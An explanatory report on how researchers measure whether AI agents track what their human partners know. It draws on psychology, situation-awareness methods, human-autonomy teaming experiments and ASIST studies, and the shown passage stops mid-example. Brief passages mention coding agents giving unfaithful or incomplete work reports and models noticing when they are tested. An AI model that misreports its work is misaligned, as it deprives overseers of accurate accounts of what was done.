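# Measuring whether AI agents know what their human partners know

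## What does it mean for an agent to know what its partner knows?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on its surroundings instead of only answering questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. The agents it describes combine a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, with a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, connects it to tools and tracks the task's progress. Coding agents now carry out long jobs on their own, editing files, running commands and changing live systems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the developer's role as shifting from writing every change toward delegating and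 supervising.

A person who delegates work to an agent no longer sees it being done. After an hour or two, the agent has a good deal of information that she lacks, some of which she needs to give sensible instructions. If the agent could tell what she knows and what she has missed, it would know what to mention, what to leave out, and when her request relies on something that is no longer true. This report covers how to measure that ability.

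A person's *knowledge state* is what she knows, wrongly believes or is unaware of about the task at a given moment. The agent's *partner model* is its estimate of that state. This estimate may show only in what the agent writes and does, and need not exist as a file or separate component, which is partly why it is hard to measure. The problem also attracts interest outside coding. DARPA, the US defence research agency, built its *ASIST* programme around software that can infer the goals and situational knowledge of human teammates and predict what they will need.

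### A table move and a meeting

A developer asks an agent to move a customer table from an old database to a new one, then goes into a meeting. To make room for the move, the agent shifts the daily customer export from noon to four o'clock and posts the new time in a team channel that she does not open. The new time is a *missed update*, which is information that someone sent her, or that she could have found, but that she did not take in. The move finishes early, and customers' records start going into the new table. She still thinks the old table is live. This is a *stale belief*, because it was true when she formed it but is now false. The move has also silently switched off an email alert that warned the team when records stopped arriving. This is an *unseen side effect*, because she did not ask for it and does not know about it.

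She comes out of the meeting and types "run the usual check on the old table".

An agent with a poor model of its partner runs the check on the old table. Every test passes because nothing has changed in that table since the move, and the agent correctly reports a pass. Its human partner takes the report to be about the live customer data, which nobody has checked.

An agent with a good partner model would work out that the usual check is meant to inspect live data, and that she names the old table because she has not heard about the switch. It would tell her that the new table is live and run the check there. Little is lost if she wanted something else, because a check only reads data. The agent would also tell her that the export now runs at four and that the alert is off. It would not tell her about the move itself, since she ordered it.

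Her words alone don't show whether she needs a correction. A developer who had read every message might type the same sentence because she wants one last look at the old table before deleting it. She doesn't need a correction, and checking the new table would be a mistake. The two developers differ in what they have seen, so the agent has to keep track of that. A test that included only the uninformed developer would reward an agent that corrects everybody.

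### True state, belief, estimate

Let *s* be the true state of the task, *b* the person's belief about *s*, and *b̂* ("b-hat") the agent's estimate of *b*. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from requests that rest on mistaken beliefs, uses nearly the same notation and gives a small example. A user's Python program stops with a "module not found" error. The package is already on the machine, but the program is running in a different Python environment (*s*). The user sees only the error, concludes that the package is missing (*b*) and asks the agent to reinstall it. If the agent obeys, the error comes back. Ruan and colleagues call such a conflict between *b* and *s* a belief-reality mismatch. An agent could find the repair by diagnosing *s* alone, but it needs *b̂* to see why the user asked for the wrong thing, and so to explain why reinstalling the package would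 not have helped.

Scoring an agent brings in one more quantity, the agent's own view of *s*, because the agent can be mistaken about the world as well as about the person. Suppose that the developer's agent registered the switch to the new table and the new export time but overlooked the alert:

| Fact | True state *s* | Her belief *b* | Agent's view of *s* | Agent's estimate *b̂* | Agent is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
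| Live table | new | old | new | new | right about *s*, wrong about *b* |
| Email alert | off | on | on | on | wrong about *s*, right about *b* |
| Export time | four | noon | four | noon | right about both |

The mistake about the live table is one we should expect from a well-informed agent. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026), a method for making language models reason from a user's point of view, calls it *perspective leakage*: the model answers from the true state of the world when the question was about the user's belief. The alert can mislead whoever scores the agent. The agent's estimate of her belief is correct, but the agent may have simply assumed that she sees whatever it sees, and its own error happens to match hers.

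### The false-belief test

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and knowledge to others that may differ from one's own. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts an argument that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made in 1978. Suppose one individual knows that the chocolate is in the basket and correctly predicts that another will look there. The first individual may have relied only on where the chocolate is, without considering what the other believes. Researchers can tell whether the prediction depends on the other's belief only when that belief is false.

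Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a case for children in 1983. The child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to point to where the character will look on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed correctly in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the study's abstract, as reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. Forgetting does not explain most of the errors, since four- to six-year-olds who pointed to the wrong place had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

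Bloom and German still think the test is a poor measure of theory of mind, and their objections also apply to software. Passing requires other abilities. The child must follow a story, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where the character *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version that replaces the character's belief with a photograph of a scene that has since changed. Similarly, an agent that has lost track of a long log could fail a question about the developer's beliefs even if it has no particular trouble with beliefs.

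Their other objection is that theory of mind involves more than passing the test. They cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill that comes close to what the developer needs. Two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or out of the room. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture to its location if the parent had missed the event. Nobody asked the children what the parent believed. Researchers who test language models similarly distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is answering questions about another's beliefs correctly, from *functional* theory of mind, which is acting well given those beliefs.

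### Common ground

In O'Neill's study, parents were either in the room or out of it, so the child could easily tell what they had missed. Qian and colleagues give rules for the general case. At time *t* the environment has a state *E*<sub>t</sub>, of which the user observes only a part, *O*<sub>t</sub>. Her new belief *B*<sub>t</sub> depends on her previous belief *B*<sub>t−1</sub> and on *O*<sub>t</sub>, never on *E*<sub>t</sub> directly. Her action follows from her goal and *B*<sub>t</sub>, it changes the environment, and the cycle repeats. When the live table switched, *E* changed, but the developer's *O* included nothing about the switch, so her belief stayed the same and she based her request on it.

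One of the rules is that a message changes only what its recipients know. This works in a story whose narrator states who heard what, but people in an office may not read every message they receive. The developer belongs to the team channel, so she received the export message, and an agent that equates receiving with knowing would mark her as informed even if she hadn't read it.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give a stricter account. People who work together rely on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they mutually share, and they add to it by a process that Clark and Brennan call *grounding*. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. After the presentation, the listener may be in any of four states:

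- State 0: she did not notice that anyone had said anything.
- State 1: she noticed, but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: she heard it correctly, but did not understand what the speaker meant.
- State 3: she understood.

The partners aim for a shared belief that the listener has reached state 3 "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The evidence they need therefore depends on the stakes, and a dead alert calls for firmer evidence than a new export time.

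Clark and Brennan stress that people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or an "uh huh", unbroken attention, or a next remark that fits what came before, and don't settle for the absence of complaints. By this standard the agent's post about the export is a presentation with no acceptance. The developer is in state 0, and the agent can't infer anything from her silence during the meeting. Her request, when it comes, is evidence about the other gap. It is a next remark that fits badly with the switch to the new table, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that she doesn't know about the switch.

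The medium also matters. Two people talking face to face can see each other and respond at once. People using email can do neither, though they can revise a message before sending it and review it afterwards. Clark and Brennan note that a delivered message may not be read promptly. An agent could address this by making the developer confirm every fact, but people try to keep the joint effort of a conversation low, and forty confirmations would take her more effort than delegating the work saved.

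### Sent, read, understood

Hospitals have measured what happens to messages after someone sends them. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (Li, Paoloni and colleagues, 2020) examined one month of radiology reports on patients discharged from an Australian emergency department. Of 1,654 reports, 70.6% had some documented sign that a clinician had acknowledged them. Some of the remaining 29.4% may have been read, since a doctor can read a report without noting it. Still, physicians from another hospital judged 54 of 157 abnormal reports without acknowledgement to be clinically significant. The hospital then made electronic acknowledgement compulsory, and in a later month the rate was 100%. That figure counts clicks on a button, and Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which timely follow-up was lacking just as often for acknowledged results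 as for unacknowledged ones.

The closest match to the unopened channel comes from cancer screening. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* traces alerts about positive stool-blood tests, some of which a software configuration error had kept from the patient's own primary care provider. Of the alerts in the affected group, 29.9% had no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of the others. After the repair, the rates were 5.4% and 6.6%, respectively. A claim that someone knows something also needs to specify a time, because the answer can depend on when you ask. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* reports that 5.43% of urgent laboratory values at another hospital had no documented acknowledgement after fifteen minutes, while only 1.00% had an acknowledgement that came more than an hour after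 dispatch.

A person can read a message without understanding it. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) reports an experiment in which 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One partner spoke an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four possible meanings by voice alone. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Speakers thought the listeners had succeeded 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had succeeded 85% of the time. In 61% of rounds, both partners believed the listener had understood, but in about half of those rounds they were wrong.

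Failure was likely in this set-up because the researchers chose ambiguous phrases and the listeners could not ask questions. But a post in a channel has no built-in reply either, and live conversation does not always prevent misunderstanding. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites a study of hospital shift changes in which, for 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern thought most important, although the interns rated the handover as high quality. Knowing what a message means does not seem to be enough to produce the overconfidence. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, found that speakers overestimated how well they were understood, but overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not do so systematically. These experiments on people cannot show whether language models overrate their own messages in the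 same way.

A test needs *ground truth*, an independently established fact about what the person knows, to compare with the agent's estimate. This is hard to establish. A log of sent messages is not enough, a read receipt is only slightly better, and a person who says she understood can be wrong half the time.

### What the partner model is not

Remembering a partner's preferences is easily confused with modeling what she knows. An agent may remember that the developer likes two-line summaries and hates interruptions without knowing that she thinks the old table is live. Her preferences change slowly, and she can state most of them if asked, but what she knows can change with every message she opens, and she cannot list the things she is unaware of. Ruan and colleagues score the user's belief separately from a "profile" of background, expertise and preferences. The two categories still overlap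 slightly, because their Python example includes the user's limited awareness of the active environment in the profile.

Two similar terms are also easy to confuse. In writing about language models, "situational awareness" often means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. In research on human teams, "situation awareness" means a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and projection of what comes next. A model that recognised every test could still wrongly assume that the developer had heard about the switch.

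Finally, the person also has an understanding of the agent, including what it can do, how far to trust it, and what it has been doing. When the agent reasons about that understanding, it is using what Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, call second-order reasoning, meaning beliefs about another's beliefs about what someone knows or wants. If the developer expects her agent to speak up about anything unusual, she will take its silence about the alert as good news, and a careful agent has to allow for that.

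*Work reports*, the messages in which an agent tells its user what it did and what state things are in, are close to this border. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how much of a task's state a reader can recover from the agent's report with how much is recoverable from the record of the run. An agent could do well on that comparison by pasting in the whole log, without estimating what its reader knows. The developer would then have to find the line about the alert among several hundred lines about a move she had ordered herself.

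## How do researchers measure what team members know?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried since the 1980s to find out what a pilot or an air traffic controller knows in the middle of a job. They call this knowledge situation awareness. Most use the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which divides situation awareness into three levels. At level 1 a person perceives the relevant facts, at level 2 she understands what they mean for her goals, and at level 3 she can predict what will happen next.

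Suppose the developer from the table move leaves her meeting and notices on a dashboard that the email alert is off. She has reached level 1. She reaches level 2 when she realises that nobody will be alerted if customer records stop arriving, and level 3 when she expects that a fault tonight would go unnoticed until morning. She may also stay at level 1, for instance if she thinks the alert was an old duplicate that someone has cleaned up. An agent that tracks which messages she has opened has some evidence about level 1 and very little about levels 2 and 3.

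Situation awareness is different from understanding how a system works. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, calls that understanding a *mental model* and treats it as long-term knowledge that a person can "run" to make predictions. Situation awareness is temporary and arises when the person applies the model to the current situation. The developer may know the database tools better than anyone else in the company and still not know that the live table has changed.

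Critics of the concept say it invites circular reasoning. If investigators infer from a pilot's mistake that he had lost awareness, they can't then use the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. They need a measure of what he knew that doesn't depend on how well he flew.

### Freezing the task

Endsley's answer was the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. She is one of the co-authors of a chapter by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, in *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, that describes the method. It works roughly as follows:

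1. Researchers list what the operator needs to know. They start from the goals of the job, work out which decisions each goal requires, and then which facts, interpretations and projections each decision requires. These become the questions.
2. The operator does the job in a simulator, and the researchers freeze it at a moment that she can't predict.
3. They blank her displays, so that she has to answer from what she already knows.
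4. They ask her questions at all three levels, then let her carry on.
5. They score her answers against the simulator's record of the moment when it stopped.

In the notation of the table move, the simulator's record gives the true state *s*, and the operator's answers give her belief *b*. Researchers can compare the two to see where she is wrong and what she believes instead. If they also asked an agent, at the same freeze, to predict her answers, they could compare its estimate *b̂* with *b*.

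One objection to blanking the displays is that it tests memory rather than awareness. A controller may not memorize every aircraft's altitude, because she knows where to look for it. Gonzalez and a colleague tested this in 2007 by having people play a computer simulation over several days, answering some questions with the display covered and others with it visible. Working memory predicted their scores only when the display was covered, and it mattered more for questions about perception than for questions about the future. Its influence also shrank as people gained practice. These results partly support the objection, particularly for beginners.

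But scores improved with practice only when the display was covered, which suggests that the open-display questions missed something people were learning. For the developer, the covered version also seems closer to what an agent needs to estimate, because she types her request with the table name she has in mind, even though the correct one may be a click away.

Francis Durso and colleagues developed a rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the controller keeps working with her displays on. She signals when she is ready for a question, and the researchers time her answer. A quick answer suggests that she knew the fact or knew where to find it.

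Endsley compared SAGAT with real-time probes in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), which covers 243 studies. Both predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT detected the differences researchers were studying, such as a better display, in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for real-time probes. She also found little support for the worries about memory and interruption. In experiments she published in 1995, freezing the simulation did not noticeably change performance.

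Endsley invented one of the two methods, and critics also object that she included only positive, statistically significant correlations when she tallied how well awareness predicts performance. Her reason was that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams that include AI, cites 47 studies from her meta-analysis in which awareness predicted performance. Readers can't tell from that number how often researchers looked for such a link and didn't find one.

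SAGAT also cannot be used during a real flight or surgical operation, because nobody can freeze one. A developer at her desk is easier to interrupt, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that researchers can measure only what they think to ask, and that asking may direct a person's attention to something she had not considered. If asked "Is the email alert on?", most developers would go straight to the alert settings, and researchers could no longer find out whether they would have thought of the alert on their own.

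### Reading awareness from the brain

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, looked for a way to measure situation awareness without asking questions. Their participants did several tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and in another condition only monitored automation. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) in 29 people and blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS, which uses near-infrared light) in 24. They also gave everyone SAGAT questions as the standard against which to judge the physiological measures.

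An EEG index of mental engagement predicted the SAGAT scores, even after the researchers accounted for workload, task difficulty and performance. The fNIRS measurements did not correlate with the scores. An agent using the EEG index might detect that its partner's attention had drifted, but the index gives only an overall level of engagement, so it would not show which update she had missed.

The SAGAT scores themselves may matter more to anyone who delegates work. People scored about half as well when they monitored automation as when they performed the tasks themselves. The developer was in a meeting and so was not even monitoring the work.

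### From one person's answers to a team's

A team can have all the knowledge it needs and still fail because the wrong member has it. Endsley therefore defines team situation awareness by whether each member knows what their responsibilities require. *Shared* situation awareness is narrower and covers only what several members all need to know. The developer needs to know about the alert because she is responsible for the data it protects, but she doesn't need to know everything the agent knows about the move.

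Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, and her colleagues set out ways in 2000 to turn individual answers into a team score. Researchers can measure the *similarity* of members' answers, their *accuracy*, or *knowledge distribution*, which is the share of important facts that at least one member knows. The developer and her agent, with the three facts from the earlier example, would score like this:

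| Measure | What researchers compare | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | her beliefs with the agent's own view | 1 of 3 |
| Accuracy | each one's view with the true state | developer 0 of 3, agent 2 of 3 |
| Knowledge distribution | the true state with the better-informed member's view | 2 of 3 |
| Accuracy of the partner model | the agent's estimate of her beliefs with her actual beliefs | 2 of 3 |

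They agree on only one fact, the state of the alert, and both are wrong about it. Researchers who measure similarity would still count this as a success. Similarity can be useful even so, since teammates who share expectations can predict each other even when the expectations are arbitrary, like passing on the right in a corridor. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Beng-Chong Lim and Katherine Klein found that similar mental models predicted better performance. Accuracy usually goes with better performance too, although some studies have found only a marginal effect.

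The last row of the table is not one of the standard measures. *Inter-positional accuracy* sounds similar, but it tests each member on the knowledge that belongs to other members' roles. Cooke found that it tends to rise as teams gain experience, and that teams perform better as it rises. But a navigator could know everything about the pilot's job without knowing what the pilot has seen in the past ten minutes. *Perceived mutual understanding* also sounds similar, but it records how similar members think their knowledge is. People can be very wrong about that, as the overconfident listeners were in the experiment with ambiguous phrases.

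*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* lists "Does team member B know Y?" among the questions researchers might ask a team member. To score the answer as a partner model, they would also have to question B. According to the review, the early work on robots did not take this step. In 2017, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues designed a detailed framework for robots to model their human teammates, but it had no way to compare the model with what the human actually knew. When Felix Gervits and colleagues tested the framework, they compared robots only with other robots. Nader Hanna and Deborah Richards studied people working with virtual agents, but they measured shared understanding by asking the people to rate it.

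### Looking at what the team does

Cooke and several colleagues came to think that questioning members one by one misses the most important part. In their theory of *interactive team cognition*, a team's thinking consists of its members' interaction, meaning who tells whom what, and when. Their example is a team whose members together have all the right knowledge but do not coordinate. Such a team will probably fail, even if each member does well on a questionnaire.

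One measure is Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). Experimenters introduce a *roadblock*, an unexpected event that members have to deal with together, such as a new target or a broken communication link. They record who noticed it, who told whom, and whether the team got past it. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as getting what the team needs, from whoever has it, soon enough to deal with the event. Involving people who have nothing to contribute does not help a team's score, so members can't do well simply by telling everyone everything.

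CAST has an advantage over SAGAT because it doesn't require anyone to stop working. But its record shows that someone told the pilot about the new target, not how the pilot understood the message. A team might also get past a roadblock by luck.

The choice of roadblock matters because crews can miss some kinds. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which the roadblocks included broken links between crew members who communicated by text chat. The crews mostly failed to notice the broken links. People who are talking expect an immediate reply, but in chat a silence could mean that the other person is busy. The researchers ended up not reporting situation awareness for that experiment. A developer who hears nothing from her agent for an hour may similarly be unable to tell whether it is still working or has lost its connection.

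Chat leaves a better record than speech. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, half of which used chat, participants had to press a key to read each message, so the log recorded when someone sent it and when the recipient opened it. The average gap was 10.5 seconds, and crews performed better when the gap was shorter. The log could not show whether the recipient had understood the message, however, and ordinary office software rarely distinguishes sending from opening this clearly.

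Cooke and colleagues also derived a score from timing alone. Their task was to photograph targets from a simulated drone. For each target, a navigator sends the pilot information at time *t*<sub>I</sub>, the pilot and photographer negotiate a height and speed at *t*<sub>N</sub>, and the photographer reports a good photograph at *t*<sub>F</sub>. The coordination score is

(*t*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>I</sub>) / (*t*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>N</sub>).

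If the information arrives at minute 0, the negotiation starts at minute 2 and the report comes at minute 3, the score is 3/1 = 3. If the pilot and photographer start negotiating at minute 0, the information arrives at minute 1 and the report again comes at minute 3, the score is 2/3. A score below 1 means that they started negotiating before they had the information. The researchers were mainly interested in how steady the score stayed over many targets. They warn that a different score doesn't by itself mean better or worse coordination.

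### A software pilot in a drone crew

Cooke's group then replaced the human pilot with a program. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built this "synthetic teammate" with ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thought, and given it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could read and write chat messages, but it had trouble with the variety of things people type, so the researchers gave its human crewmates templates to follow.

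Thirty crews of three took part, each flying five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten crews the program was the pilot. In another ten, the control crews, an inexperienced volunteer flew. The pilot in the last ten was a trained experimenter who asked for information and passed it on at the right moments. The navigator and photographer were always volunteers. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, published the main comparison, and Cooke and colleagues give the detailed figures:

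| Average | Software pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (starts at 1,000, minus penalties) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates volunteered per mission | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
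| Inquiries about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests per mission | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the software pilot had about the same overall mission score as the control crews. Their 44-point lead could easily have been due to chance. But the software crews were less efficient at each target than the control crews, and crews with an expert pilot beat both groups on nearly everything. The expert crews also improved over the missions, while the software crews got worse.

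Malfunctions caused some of that decline. In four missions the program stopped interacting with its crewmates, even when they wrote to it in the proper format, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the program had averaged 889, above the human pilots' average, but with real people it averaged 608. Anyone who evaluates an agent with simulated partners should probably expect its scores to drop somewhat when it works with people.

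The message counts come closest to measuring what the pilot knew about its partners' knowledge. Team researchers distinguish *pushing* information (volunteering it) from *pulling* it (requesting it). Butchibabu (2016), a study of how human teams share information, starts from the premise that high-performing teams anticipate what their members need instead of waiting for them to ask. Cooke's group had seen the same tendency in 20 earlier all-human crews. Over five missions, the crews' status updates increased and their inquiries about one another fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, although that fall could have been due to chance.

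In the experiment with the software pilot, inquiries fell sharply in both kinds of human crew but stayed flat in the software crews. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the software crews asked for information more than they volunteered it, and had not developed the implicit coordination of the better teams. Their counts only partly support this. The software crews volunteered about 15 updates per mission and made fewer than six inquiries, so they volunteered more than they asked, at least in these two categories. They also made fewer inquiries than the human crews, even in the last mission. The figures show that the software crews exchanged few updates or inquiries and didn't change with experience.

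Even a high count of volunteered messages would be weak evidence of a partner model. The expert pilot followed a script that prescribed what to ask and tell at each target. The script worked very well and didn't require the pilot to track what each crewmate had seen, because every target called for the same information in the same order. A developer's afternoon is much less regular, and an agent following a script written in advance could not tell which changes she had missed.

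Roadblocks, which in this experiment were new targets that appeared mid-mission, are a harder test because a script for routine targets doesn't cover them. The odds of getting past a roadblock were about four times as high for crews with an expert pilot as for crews with an inexperienced one, and about seven times as high as for crews with the software pilot. The difference between the software and inexperienced crews could again be due to chance. Whether a crew met a roadblock depended on where it flew, and the expert crews met more of them, so the groups did not face identical tests.

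Demir and colleagues found a clearer difference in how crews dealt with roadblocks. The software crews had significantly lower CAST scores than the all-human crews, and the researchers attribute this to a lack of anticipation and coordination. The all-human crews include those with the expert pilot, so the comparison calls for some caution. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues examined how far the same crews reorganised themselves when conditions changed. Expert crews changed their communication, their use of the controls and how the aircraft flew. Control crews changed the last two but made little change to their communication, and software crews changed little in any of the three.

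None of this shows what the program took its crewmates to know, because nobody asked it. There was a precedent for asking. Gonzalez and a colleague had built another ACT-R model that observed a simulated battlefield, and in 2004 they gave it SAGAT questions about what it perceived, understood and expected. The procedure worked, although Gonzalez and colleagues say they still needed comparable human answers to judge whether the model's awareness resembled a person's. The questions were about the battlefield, so the answers measured the model's own view of *s*. To measure its partner model, they would have had to ask it where the commander *thought* the enemy vehicles were, and then check its answer with the commander. In 2022 the National Academies still listed whether an AI system performs better when it is aware of the state of its human teammates as an open research question.

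### How well do people do it?

It would be unfair to hold an agent to a standard that people don't meet. The psychologist Boaz Keysar, who showed that speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them, also studied whether listeners consider what a speaker doesn't know. In his *director task*, two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and one of them, the director, tells the other which objects to move. Some compartments are closed on the director's side, so the listener can see objects that the director can't.

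In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003), Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr tested whether listeners use what they know about a partner's knowledge. The listener hid an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a paper bag, and knew that the director didn't know what was inside. The director then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both of them could see. To choose correctly, the listener only had to remember who knew about the roll. Even so, 71% of listeners tried to move the bag at least once in four such trials, and 46% did so in at least two.

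These adults had hidden the object themselves. If asked during the game whether the director knew what was in the bag, they would presumably have said no. They had the knowledge but did not reliably use it when they acted, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The experimenters had picked a word that fitted both the hidden object and the visible one, so people surely make this mistake less often in ordinary conversation. But the developer's "old table" is the same kind of phrase, because what it refers to depends on what the speaker has heard.

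## Can software infer what a person does not know by watching them work?

The listeners in Keysar's experiment knew what the director had missed because they had hidden the object themselves. A software agent usually has only a record of what people do, and perhaps of what they say, and must infer what they know from that. To test whether its inferences are correct, researchers need ground truth about what each person knows. The cleanest way to get it is to decide what to tell each person and keep a record.

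To test agents on the export message that the developer missed, a company could wait for people to miss messages and then ask them what they had known, but this brings the problems of acknowledgement and overconfidence. It could instead send the message to a random half of its developers and withhold it from the rest. Random choice matters because people who skip messages probably differ from people who read them. They may be busier, for instance, and an agent could score well just by recognising busy people.

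The record still shows only what the experimenter told each person. Someone who received the message may forget it, and someone who didn't may hear the new time from a colleague. Researchers in DARPA's ASIST programme encountered forms of both problems.

### Three kinds of training

The first ASIST study took place in Minecraft, a video game whose world researchers can rebuild to suit an experiment. Huang (2023) and colleagues had 57 people search a damaged building for victims, each playing alone in three ten-minute missions. A green victim was worth 10 points and took 7.5 seconds to rescue. A yellow victim was worth 30 points and took 15 seconds, but all the yellow victims died five minutes into the mission. Yellow victims earned players 2 points per second of rescue time and green ones 1.33, so it made sense to rescue the yellow ones first. Players also had a detection device that, at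 the door of a room, printed "beep" if there were only green victims inside and "beep beep" if there was at least one yellow.

Everyone played the same game, but the researchers explained more of it to some players than to others. They taught 19 players about both the device and the points, 19 about the points only, and 19 about neither. Players then took a quiz on what they had learned and went back to the slides if they got something wrong. Training improved their scores, which averaged 398 points with both kinds of training, 366 with one and 342 with neither.

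Six research groups built agents to follow the players. Three of these agents inferred which training each player had received, at each of three pauses in a mission and again at the end. Three graduate students who had helped run the experiment made the same judgements from video. Each time a victim came into view, they also predicted whether the player would rescue it next.

| | Training condition correct | Next rescue correct |
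|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | not given |
| Human observers | 61.7% | 67% |
| Agent 3 | 74.7% | 70% |
| Agent 6 | 64% | 76% |
| Agent 7 | 80% | 96% |

The observers did much better than chance, and all three agents did better than the observers. But the agents received players' survey answers and the game's log, which recorded every action and location with a time stamp. The observers had only a recording of the player's screen, which they could watch only once, at normal speed. The agents' developers also reported their own results.

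At each pause, an experimenter asked the player which type of victim they would save next. The observers could hear the answers, which may have hurt their performance. Some players said yellow but then rescued a green victim on the way because they thought it would be hard to find again. Huang and colleagues suspect that the observers put too much weight on these statements, while the agents relied mainly on behaviour.

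Human observers are still a useful baseline, because they give some idea of how much a player's behaviour reveals. Here it revealed a fair amount, since pairs of observers who judged the same players agreed well beyond chance, with kappa values of 0.52 to 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But some of their mistakes would be hard for anyone to avoid. One player with both kinds of training rescued whichever victim came first throughout the first mission and only started to use the beeps in the second. The observer took this player to be untrained. Another player, who had learned about neither the device nor the points, rescued only yellow victims before the five-minute mark. The observer decided that this player knew the points, but a player who was just racing to reach the yellow victims before they died would have behaved the same way.

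The observer may have been partly right in the first of these mistakes, because a player who passes a quiz and then ignores the beeps for ten minutes might have forgotten what they mean. But the researchers scored the observer against the training record, so "untrained" counted as wrong whatever the player remembered at the time.

It was also an easier problem than the one the developer's agent faces. The researchers had fixed the knowledge in question before the game began, and the agents chose among three options they knew in advance. By the end, the agents had seen half an hour of play. The developer's agent has to work out from one typed sentence whether she has heard about a change that happened during her meeting.

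### One player with a different legend

In the second study, the researchers put players in teams of three and gave one member of each team a false belief (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021, *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*). Players carried numbered marker blocks that they could leave near the door of a room, and each player's screen showed a legend explaining the numbers. For two players, 1 meant "no victim here" and 2 meant "regular victim here". For the third, these meanings were swapped. For all three, 3 meant a critical victim. Nobody told the players that their legends might differ, so when a teammate marked an empty room with a 1, the third player would think someone was inside.

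Soares and colleagues built an agent called ToMCAT to work out which player had the odd legend. It uses a *dynamic Bayes net*, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities and repeated for every second of the game. ToMCAT observes whether a victim is in each player's field of view and when a player puts down a 1 or a 2. From this it infers:

- whether the player has noticed a victim
- which legend the player received
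- which legend the team as a whole has adopted
- which of the three players has the odd one.

In the model, players notice every victim on their screen and remember it for about five seconds. If a player places a marker much later than that, ToMCAT treats it as a marker for an empty spot.

A simplified example shows how the odds shift. Suppose that players follow their own legend 80% of the time, and leave aside the possibility that the team has agreed on a common one. Before anyone places a marker, each player has a one in three chance of holding the odd legend. Then player 3 sees a regular victim and puts down a 1. If player 3 has the odd legend, the chance of this is 0.8. If one of the others has it, the chance is 0.2. The new probability for player 3 is

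(⅓ × 0.8) / (⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.2) = 0.67.

Repeating the calculation for each new marker gives these rounded figures:

| Event | Player 1 has it | Player 2 has it | Player 3 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Player 3 marks a victim with 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Player 3 does so again | 6% | 6% | 89% |
| Player 1 marks a victim with 2 | 1% | 6% | 93% |

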